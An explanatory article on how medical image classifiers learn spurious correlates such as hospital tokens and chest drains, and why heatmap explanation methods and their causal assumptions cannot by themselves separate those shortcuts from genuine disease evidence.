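# Telling Disease Evidence from Spurious Correlates in Explanations of Medical Image Classifiers

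## How a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A medical image classifier takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a probability that the patient has a certain disease. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rule from examples rather than from a programmer. That rule can give correct diagnoses while having little to do with the disease. The network may have learned to recognise the hospital that treats the sickest patients, or a tube that a doctor inserted after making the diagnosis. Such features are called spurious correlates because they occur with the diagnosis in the data, but the disease does not produce them. A spurious correlate that a classifier has learned to use is called a shortcut. Researchers look for shortcuts with explanation methods, which usually colour an image according to how much each part contributed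 to the output. Whether researchers can use such a picture to tell a shortcut from a sign of disease depends on what the method computes and on facts about the disease that no method takes as input.

### Learning from labelled images

Training starts with a large collection of images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built a detector typical of its generation, a convolutional neural network with about seven million adjustable numbers (parameters). Such a network is a stack of layers that slide small filters across the image. For each training image, the network outputs a probability, and a loss function scores that probability against the label. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the loss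 is highest for confident mistakes. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and goes through the collection many times. The team set aside some images to decide when to stop training, and others, the test set, to measure the detector's performance.

The training loss depends only on the classifier's output and the label. Any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not it shows disease. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that this kind of training selects "any feature that is sufficient to reliably discriminate".

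In the X-rays that Zech's team used, the hospital of origin was one such feature. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The team trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the test images from these two hospitals.

The standard measure of a classifier's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC). It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing yields 0.5, a perfect ranking yields 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to score images without the disease higher. Zech and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.861 by ranking patients by hospital alone, without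 using the images.

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms, they are zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds but not in probabilities. A two-class network also produces a raw score for each class, and the difference between the scores is the log-odds of disease. Going from 1.2% to 34.2% is a step of about 3.8, so recognising a Mount Sinai image multiplies the odds of pneumonia by roughly 43 before the network uses any evidence from the lungs.

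Newer classifiers are often built on a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad set of images. Developers leave it unchanged and train only a small final stage on top. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, see no reason why this should help, because if the foundation model picks up a non-disease feature that correlates with the label, the final stage will use it. For microscope images of tissue, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the medical centre substantially influences every model in its comparison.

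### Four types of feature

Disease evidence is an image feature that the disease itself produces. In pneumonia, inflamed lung tissue fills with fluid and shows up on an X-ray as a whitish patch called an opacity.

A treatment trace is a visible result of care. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. The drain follows from the disease only through a clinician's decision, and a patient who has just arrived does not have one yet. Kina and Petersen trained a network on X-rays in which drains and pneumothorax mostly occurred together, then divided the test images. Where drain and disease agreed, the AUC was 0.995. Where patients with a pneumothorax had no drain and the others did, it was 0.23, which means that when one patient with the disease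 was paired with one without, the network ranked the wrong patient higher about three times out of four. The test set held only 100 images, though ten training runs gave nearly the same figure. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller gap for MedCLIP, a model that learned from images and medical text together. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, but they also found drains in X-rays that the dataset listed as having none.

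Acquisition marks come from how an image is made and stored. The most obvious example is the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray field to show left and right, which differs between hospitals. Borders can be as informative, and networks have identified an X-ray's source collection from its border alone with over 90% accuracy, according to *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020). Other marks are spread across the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have achieved little. A scanner's signature can also change over time, through sensor wear or a software update. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* points out that this is a danger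 for studies that recruit one group of patients after another, because the device's age then correlates with the diagnosis.

Medical images contain information about patient traits such as age, sex and skin tone. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes classifiers that relied on signs of patients' sex and race, which people cannot see, to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Such traits can be easier to detect than the disease. One network in *Drop the shortcuts* detected race with an AUC of 0.948 and radiological findings with an AUC of 0.744.

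Hospitals and patient traits often act as confounders, variables that influence both the diagnosis label and the image. Published groupings differ. *Source Matters* (2024) separates patient-level confounders from environmental ones, and puts hospital devices in the same class as image tags. That is sensible for cleaning a dataset, but it hides the fact that the presence of a drain, unlike that of a tag, depends on the disease. Some features, such as the projection of a chest X-ray, are hard to place in any scheme. Technicians usually take the X-ray from behind a standing patient, but they take it from the front if the patient cannot leave the bed, so the projection becomes a sign of how ill the patient is.

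### What the explanation methods compute

Most explanation methods produce an attribution map, or heatmap, which scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the classifier's output. The methods differ in how they define contribution.

The input gradient is the rate at which the class score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A single backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel, and the resulting map shows its size but not its sign. The method's weakness is that a gradient describes only very small changes. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the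 output is 1.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image that stands for the absence of signal, often a black one, and adds up the gradients along a straight line to the real image. For pixel i the attribution is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output, x the image and x′ the baseline. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference in output, and in the example above x receives its full credit of 1. The choice of baseline and path affects which features the map highlights, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses. The formula shows why: a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets exactly zero. Air is dark on an ordinary X-ray, so with a black baseline the air of a pneumothorax may receive almost nothing even if the classifier relies on it.

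*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that gradient maps of single pixels tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), instead uses the network's last convolutional layer. This layer produces small grids, called feature maps, that each record where some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The grids in their networks measured 14 by 14, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small token can disappear inside it.

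*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adds features one at a time and records how much each changes the model's output. A feature's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders. Suppose the air of a pneumothorax alone raises a classifier's log-odds by 1, a drain alone raises them by 3, and both together also raise them by 3. The air adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, while the drain adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. The SHAP values are therefore 0.5 for the air and 2.5 for the drain. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times its difference from its average. Most networks cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages over plausible values for it, often using the simplifying assumption that features are independent, which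 is plainly false for drains and collapsed lungs.

These methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while averaging over the orders in which the numbers are changed from baseline to input splits the credit equally. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

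*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that scores concepts a person can name, such as chest drains, instead of pixels. A researcher collects images that show the concept, along with random other images, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer of the network. This gives a direction in that layer from "no drain" to "drain". The concept score is the share of pneumothorax images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for pneumothorax. Because even a random set of images yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose score differs reliably from 0.5. The method can detect only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test.

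### Counterfactual images

A classifier counterfactual is a slightly altered version of a real image that the classifier labels differently from the original. *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook, contains a crude example. Its children's chest X-rays carry a planted artefact, which is a mark that researchers add so that they know the shortcut in advance. Here the mark is a bright square, in the top left corner for pneumonia and in the bottom right for normal. After a network had trained on these images, covering the corners of one pneumonia image cut the predicted probability of pneumonia from 1.0 to 0.40, which flipped the label even though the lungs in the image were unchanged.

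A patient counterfactual is an estimate of how the same patient's image would have looked if the disease, or another cause, had been different. Suppose a patient's X-ray shows a collapsed lung, a drain and a hospital token. For a classifier that relies on the token, the nearest classifier counterfactual may be the same X-ray with the token erased. In the patient counterfactual where the lung never collapsed, the lung would be inflated, the drain would be absent because no doctor would have inserted it, and the token would still be there if the patient had come to the same hospital. Because nobody can take that X-ray, estimating it requires assumptions about what causes what, which can be written down as a structural causal model.

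### Three separate questions

Which features the classifier uses is a fact about the network, and an experimenter can investigate it by changing a feature and recording the output, as with the covered corners.

Whether an explanation correctly shows which features the classifier used is a question about the explanation method. In *When Explanations Lie*, integrated gradients placed 57% of their attribution inside the planted square on one image, while Grad-CAM placed 2% there for the same network. Judging a method is much harder without a known answer, because an odd heatmap may come from an odd classifier or a faulty method. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test to distinguish the two, so they argued from axioms instead.

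Whether the disease produces the features a classifier uses is a fact about patients, not about the classifier. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an essay from CHAI, a research group on causality in healthcare, describes a classifier that correctly identified a brain tumour while the explanation pointed to the eyeball. The explanation may have been accurate about the classifier, but eyeballs do not cause tumours. Even a heatmap in the expected place can mislead. *Mask of Truth* warns that a model analysing photographs of the retina can focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

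A good score on test images from the same source as the training images does not show whether a classifier relies on evidence of disease or on a spurious correlate. In a toy example by Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position both classify every test image with this arrangement correctly. Their scores are identical because the score depends only on outputs and labels, not on heatmaps or information about how the features arose.

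Test scores can even improve as the shortcut gets stronger. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Many of the pooled pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and the network can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital. The team then built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on external images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the divergence is far too large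 to be explained by that.

External tests cannot always show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Its score may fall because unfamiliar equipment changes how the disease itself looks. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites an average AUC loss of 0.05 between scanner makes and protocols in prostate MRI. A classifier can also keep its score while using a shortcut, if the shortcut works at every test site. Doctors in most hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains, so a classifier that detects drains could do well in all of them and, as Zech and colleagues warn, still miss the untreated patient in the emergency department.

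## Why a heatmap cannot say whether a feature comes from the disease

An invented example, small enough to calculate in full, shows the difficulty. Half the patients in a collection of chest X-rays have a certain lung disease. An opacity, L, appears in 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. A marker in the corner of the image, M, appears in 95% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the opacity and the marker occur independently. Each feature has the value +1 when present and −1 when absent.

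Bayes' rule gives the best possible classifier. The presence of the opacity multiplies the odds of disease by 80/20 = 4, and its absence divides them by 4. For the marker the factor is 95/5 = 19. Half the patients are ill, so the odds start at 1 and the log-odds at 0, and adding the two pieces of evidence gives

log-odds of disease = 1.39 L + 2.94 M,

where 1.39 and 2.94 are the natural logarithms of 4 and 19. A flexible network with enough of these X-rays to learn from would approach this formula, because no other rule has a lower expected loss.

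Each feature is present in half of all images, so its average is 0, and its score in the usual form of SHAP is its weight times +1 if present or −1 if absent. When both are present, the opacity gets 1.39 and the marker gets 2.94, which is 68% of the total.

The marker's weight is so much larger than the opacity's that the classifier's prediction always follows the marker, which makes it correct for 95% of patients. At a new hospital, half the patients are again ill and the opacity is as informative as before, but staff put the marker on half of all X-rays regardless of illness. The classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. A classifier that used only the opacity would be correct for 80% of patients at both hospitals.

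| Opacity | Marker | Classifier's log-odds | Patients who are ill, original collection | Patients who are ill, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | +4.33 | 98.7% | 80% |
| present | absent | −1.56 | 17.4% | 80% |
| absent | present | +1.56 | 82.6% | 20% |
| absent | absent | −4.33 | 1.3% | 20% |

An X-ray with both features has the same heatmap in both places, 1.39 for the opacity and 2.94 for the marker. The calculation uses the classifier, the image and the average of each feature, none of which has changed. The relation between the marker and the disease has changed, but the calculation does not use it.

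### Two causal graphs with the same heatmap

Whether the marker's 68% is a problem depends on what the marker is. A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In one possible graph, the disease graph, arrows run from the disease to both L and M. M is then a second sign of the disease, perhaps fluid at the base of the lung, and a more reliable one than the opacity.

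In the other graph, the site graph, the collection pools 500 patients from a referral centre with 500 from a screening clinic. At the referral centre, 475 of the patients are ill, and technicians put a metal token on every X-ray. At the clinic, 25 are ill, and nobody uses a token. The site is therefore a confounder. In the pooled collection, 95% of the 500 ill patients have the token, compared with 5% of the 500 healthy patients. If the opacity depends only on the disease, every combination of disease, opacity and marker is exactly as frequent as under the disease graph. For instance, patients who are ill and show both features make up 38% of the collection under either graph.

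Because the two graphs produce the same frequencies, they lead to the same best classifier, which gives the same heatmap for the same image. This holds for any explanation method, because a method given identical inputs cannot return systematically different outputs. Diagnosis labels would not help, since the two graphs produce the same frequencies for those too, and neither would a million more X-rays from the same two sites. A chest drain fits another graph, in which the disease leads to a clinician's decision, which leads to the drain. With suitable rates, that graph also produces the same frequencies.

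If nobody had the disease, the marker would appear in 5% of X-rays under the disease graph but in 50% under the site graph, because the referral centre would still use its tokens. A structural causal model represents such differences as equations. A record of where each X-ray came from would also help tell the graphs apart. Within a single site, the marker would still accompany the disease under the disease graph, but not under the site graph. That information about the patients has to come from a source other than the classifier.

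Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, made a similar argument about brain recordings. They start from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, one causes the other or they have a common cause. In an experiment on perception, researchers can choose at random which stimulus a person receives. If brain activity then varies with the stimulus, the stimulus must be the cause. Researchers can't assign lung disease at random, so any of these causal relationships could explain why a feature varies with the disease in a collection of medical images.

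Their paper also shows that a model that infers a cause from its effects can mislead both by using features the cause does not produce and by ignoring features it does. Suppose a disease produces feature X₁, which in turn produces X₂. Once a classifier has X₁, X₂ adds no information about the disease, so the best classifier can ignore X₂ even though it is a real effect of the disease. A feature missing from a heatmap may therefore still be evidence of disease.

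### Why consistent heatmaps are no evidence of a disease mechanism

A feature can be highlighted consistently across images and retrained networks without coming from the disease. In the example, this would happen under either graph. Ignoring sign, the marker's share of the attribution is 68% in every image, and networks trained on fresh samples from the same sites would all approach the same formula. This consistency shows that the marker is strongly associated with the diagnosis and easy to learn, which can also be true of a hospital token.

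Inconsistent heatmaps do not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut either. *Signal or noise?*, a study of classifiers for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), compared networks that differed only in their random starting point. All performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. When several features carry overlapping information, equally good networks can rely on them to different degrees.

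*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this observation into a theorem with a computer-checked proof. The theorem concerns rankings of features by importance when the features are collinear, meaning they rise and fall together. Suppose one network relies more on feature A, and another, equally accurate, relies more on feature B. A ranking that is faithful to each network puts A first for one and B first for the other, so it is not stable. Using the same ranking for both would make it stable but wrong about at least one of them. Avoiding both problems requires leaving A and B unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The theorem assumes nothing about which feature the disease produces, so a ranking may be stable for reasons unrelated to medicine.

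### Suppressor variables

A heatmap can also highlight a feature that has no statistical association with the disease. Let x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, where only the signal depends on the disease. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting the disease. But x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, so the best predictor gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x₁. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it removes noise from another feature.

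Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel might pick up brain activity plus the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat, yet the heartbeat-only channel can get the larger weight. In one of their simulations, the informative channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other channel 0.04. The best linear combination reached 0.92, but only by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could both remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

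The same can happen with X-rays. The brightness of a patch of lung depends on both its fluid content and the exposure setting, while the brightness of shoulder bone may depend mostly on the exposure. A classifier that subtracts the shoulder's brightness from the lung's would measure fluid more accurately. Its heatmap would highlight the shoulder, which a radiologist could easily mistake for a shortcut. Removing the shoulder from the training images would make the classifier worse, whereas removing the hospital token should lower its accuracy on the original collection but raise it elsewhere.

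Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of explanation methods do in a slightly more general case (XAI stands for explainable AI). The class z is +1 or −1, and the features are x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best linear classifier are then in the proportion

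w₁ : w₂ = 1 : −c·s₁/s₂.

With the paper's illustrative values of c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is 1 to −1.01. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so it gives the suppressor slightly more importance than the informative feature. SHAP in its usual form also gives x₂ a non-zero score whenever x₂ is not exactly zero. Integrated gradients has the same problem, and so does LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the image. The nearest classifier counterfactual also changes x₂ as well as x₁, because the shortest route across the decision boundary runs in the direction of the weights.

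Some methods did give the suppressor a score of zero, and all of these use statistics of the training data as well as the classifier. The simplest, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the classifier's output. In the example x₁ − x₂, the output is pure signal, which has no covariance with the noise, so x₂ scores zero. But Pattern still scores the marker higher than the opacity. Their covariance in the invented collection is 0.54, so the opacity scores 1.39 + 0.54 × 2.94 = 2.98 and the marker scores 2.94 + 0.54 × 1.39 = 3.69. These scores are the same under the disease graph and the site graph. Covariances can show that a feature is unrelated to the diagnosis, but not why another feature is related to it.

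It is uncertain how much suppressors distort heatmaps of real medical images. The formulas from Wilming's team apply to a linear classifier with two features, and the team does not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LIME and several other methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, but it also says the effect's size in practice is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

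*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a minimum requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property, under which a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. The paper argues that a method without this property cannot be used to answer questions about confounding, because it cannot even separate features associated with the disease from features that are not. Having the property would still not be enough, because a method could have it and still highlight the hospital token, which is also associated with the disease.

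They also object to a common check on heatmaps, which removes the highlighted features and tests whether the classifier gets worse. If it does, researchers call the heatmap faithful. But removing a suppressor also makes the classifier worse, so a heatmap that highlights one passes the check. Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a classifier needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Age will appear important across patients, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

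### The reply that a heatmap explains the model and not the world

Defenders of heatmaps can answer this criticism by saying that a heatmap is meant to describe the classifier, not the disease. CHAI argues in its essay that explainable AI "explains the model, not the world". Its example is a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. A doctor will naturally take this to mean that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the explanation only shows what raised the system's estimate. CHAI thinks that doctors are used to such distinctions and can decide for themselves how useful the explanations are once they know of the danger of misreading them.

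The reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up the claim that matters most for telling disease evidence from a spurious correlate. In the marker example, the 68% accurately describes the classifier, and a developer who sees it and knows that M is a metal token has good reason to reject the classifier. But that reason depends on the developer's own knowledge that tokens do not come from lung disease. When the developer has no such knowledge, as with a faint texture that might be early scarring or a scanner's signature, the heatmap gives no reason to prefer either reading.

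A heatmap also doesn't show what the classifier responds to within the highlighted area. *Signal or noise?* points out that when a heatmap highlights the T-wave in an electrocardiogram (the bump after each heartbeat's main spike), the classifier could be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing.

Even the statement that a classifier uses a feature is ambiguous. In the example x₁ − x₂, a real change in the noise alters both features equally and leaves the output unchanged, but editing x₂ alone changes the output. The classifier depends on x₂ in the sense that its formula contains it, but the purpose of that term is to make the output independent of the noise. Haufe and colleagues apply this to a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex or race. The weight may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features.

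Researchers disagree about whether SHAP should describe the model or the data. They differ on how SHAP should fill in the value of a missing feature. The interventional version draws the value without regard to the remaining features, while the conditional version draws it from images that resemble the one being explained in those features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the interventional version on the grounds that attribution is a causal question about the model's own inputs.

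Conditional SHAP can assign importance to a feature that the classifier ignores. In the marker example, suppose a classifier ignores the opacity and outputs 2.94 M. Of the images with an opacity, 77% also have the marker, compared with 50% of all images. Conditioning on the presence of the opacity therefore raises the expected output from 0 to 1.59. Conditional SHAP assigns half of this increase to the opacity, about 0.8, or 27% of the total when both features are present. A radiologist would see a reassuring patch of colour over the lung, although the classifier does not use that region. Interventional SHAP correctly assigns the opacity zero.

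The interventional version tests the model on combinations of features that rarely occur, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports the objection that this can produce implausibly large scores for strongly correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. The interventional version seems better for finding shortcuts, since the aim is to learn what the classifier responds to, but neither version distinguishes the disease graph from the site graph.

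### How the baseline changes a map

With integrated gradients, the user also chooses a baseline image. For the classifier 1.39 L + 2.94 M and an image with both features, a baseline with neither feature gives the opacity 2.77 and the marker 5.89, so the marker again gets 68% of the attribution. If the baseline contains the marker but not the opacity, the opacity still gets 2.77 and the marker gets nothing. The map then no longer shows the shortcut, even though the classifier and the image are the same.

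Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied the choice of baseline on three kinds of medical image, including esophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet as a coloured or shaded plot. In some disorders the normal pressure waves are absent, which leaves low values in the plot. A baseline of zeros can therefore hide the abnormal area, just as a black baseline can hide the air of a pneumothorax.

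The team found that for brain MRI scans, 65% of the attribution fell outside the abnormality outlined in the dataset when the baseline was zeros, 84% when it was ones and 81% when it was a blurred copy of the scan. The maps were all of one classifier, but they differed enough to change what a reader would conclude from them.

Geiger's team proposes a stricter standard for the baseline. It should give the classifier almost no evidence of the disease, look like a plausible medical image and stay close to the original. They use a generative model to produce a healthy-looking version of the patient's own scan. With these baselines, the share of attribution outside the outline fell to about 60% for brain MRI, and to 72% for manometry, down from 85% with zeros. For chest X-rays, the best result was 85%, compared with 92% for zeros and 87% for a blurred copy.

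A map that falls on the abnormality is easier for a doctor to accept, but it does not necessarily describe the classifier more accurately. If the classifier relies on a token in the corner, an accurate map should colour the corner, and the overlap score would count that as an error. In their own check, the team deleted everything outside the outline from a map, then removed pixels from the image in the order of their remaining scores. The classifier's confidence should have fallen quickly if the outlined area contained what mattered, but it did not. Either the classifier was using something outside the outline or the altered pixels disturbed it in other ways, and the experiment could not show which.

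What a healthy version of the patient should look like depends on which graph is correct. Under the disease graph, the same patient without the disease would probably not have the token, so the baseline should leave it out. Under the site graph, the patient would still have gone to the referral centre, so the baseline should keep it. But a baseline with the token fails the team's requirement of low evidence, because the classifier gives a clear lung with a token an 83% probability of disease. Choosing a medically correct baseline therefore requires already knowing whether the disease produces the token, which the map was supposed to help find out.

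### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a healthy baseline and the right version of SHAP do not guarantee a dependable account of the classifier itself. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for a large family of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, the scores for that model are the sums of the scores for the other two. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which their inventors presented as advantages.

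Suppose two models each take a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first outputs x itself. The second model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in the feature from x = 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, and nobody could tell from the score which model they had.

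The general result concerns a user who applies some rule to the attribution scores to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether its output changes when a certain feature changes. Bilodeau's team measures how often the rule is right when the behaviour is present and how often it is right when the behaviour is absent, using the least favourable model in each case. For a complete and linear attribution method, these two rates add up to at most 1. Someone who ignores the scores and randomly answers yes 70% of the time gets rates of 0.7 and 0.3, which also add up to 1. The proof assumes a moderately rich class of models, in which a model can change its behaviour near the image and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

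One corollary concerns spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. No rule based on the watermark's attribution score is guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether the model is sensitive to the watermark. This weakens the reply that a heatmap at least explains the model. But the result covers the worst case, and heatmaps may usually be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. Experiments are needed to measure how often heatmaps go wrong in practice. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which whether a watermark was informative about the class explained no more than 3% of the variation in the attribution it received.

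The theorems do not cover every case. For a linear model, as in the marker example, the scores do determine the behaviour, because the output changes at a constant rate with each feature. A plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change, and it would distinguish the two one-feature models. The theorems do not apply to Grad-CAM, because its scores do not add up to the difference in output, but this is not evidence that Grad-CAM works better.

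The most useful option is to state the question exactly, then change the feature many times and record the model's output each time. Once the question is defined, such repeated queries can outperform complex attribution methods, according to Bilodeau and colleagues. In the marker example, a single query shows that the classifier relies on the marker, because erasing it from an image with both features lowers the classifier's probability of disease from 98.7% to 17.4%. The drop is just as large whether the marker is fluid in the lung or a piece of metal, so it doesn't show whether the marker comes from the disease.

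## Causal models of how a medical image arises

A structural causal model states the known or assumed causes of an image's features. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. A causal graph shows the same causes as arrows, without the equations.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) recommends that researchers draw such a graph for their own dataset, using records of how the images and labels were produced. It defines A as a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values changes the probability of B with everything else held fixed. Leaving out an arrow is also a strong claim, because it asserts no direct effect.

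### The graph for a chest X-ray

A patient's age, sex and other traits affect the anatomy directly and also influence which diseases the patient develops. Disease then changes the anatomy, for instance by filling part of a lung with fluid. Castro and colleagues treat the anatomy as a separate, unobserved variable and the image as an imperfect measurement of it. The scanner, its settings and the projection affect how the anatomy appears in the image. The hospital determines which scanner takes the image and which marker tokens appear at its edge.

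Disease also affects the image through treatment. A chest drain, for example, lets a collapsed lung expand again, so an X-ray taken a day later may show the drain clearly but little of the collapse.

The label's place in the causal model depends on how the label was made. Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole cannot change what a pathologist finds in the tissue, so a biopsy result stands in for the disease, which caused the mole's appearance. But an edit could sway a dermatologist who labels the mole "suspicious" from the photograph, so the image causes that label. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to place, because the radiologist may have known the patient's blood test results. A radiologist may also infer a pneumothorax from a chest drain, and then some of the association between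 drain and label comes from the labelling.

### Predicting a cause from its effect

Diagnosis from images is usually an anticausal task: the classifier infers a cause, the disease, from its effect, the image. The classifier's answer depends on both how the disease looks and how common it is. In the invented collection of the previous section, half the patients were ill, and an opacity on its own meant an 80% chance of disease. At a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, the same opacity multiplies the odds of disease by 4, from 1/9 to 4/9, which is only a 31% chance.

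Castro and colleagues call this a prevalence shift, and developers can correct for it if they know the new disease rate. They distinguish it from an acquisition shift, where a new scanner or protocol changes how anatomy appears in the image, and from a manifestation shift, where the disease affects the anatomy differently. Developers cannot correct for a manifestation shift without strong assumptions about what changed. All three shifts can lower a classifier's score in an external test even if the classifier uses no shortcut.

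### Confounding and selection

Age is a confounder if it both makes a disease more likely and changes how the bones look. Comparing only patients of the same age removes the resulting association between the bones and the disease. Backdoor adjustment builds this comparison into training. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists it among earlier approaches to chest X-rays.

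Selection can create an association between things that are unrelated in the population. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have a lung disease, 100 have a pacemaker and 10 have both, which is the number expected if the two are unrelated. A hospital takes X-rays only of people with at least one of the two. Its collection contains 100 people with the disease, of whom 10 have a pacemaker, and 90 people without the disease, all of whom have one. A classifier trained on these images would learn to treat a pacemaker as evidence against the disease. Inclusion in the collection is called a collider because both the disease and the pacemaker affect it.

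Collections of moles with biopsy results also have a selection problem. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors biopsy a mole only if it already looks suspicious, so the collection does not represent moles in general. Adjusting for more variables does not always help, because adjusting for a collider creates an association, just as selection does. Researchers need the causal graph to decide which variables to adjust for.

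### Why "caused by the disease" is too loose a test

Defining disease evidence as any feature that the disease causes is too broad, because it would include treatments. A chest drain would count as evidence of pneumothorax, since the drain would not be there without the pneumothorax. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* gives pacemakers as another example of a treatment that correlates with the diagnosis and so becomes an easy shortcut.

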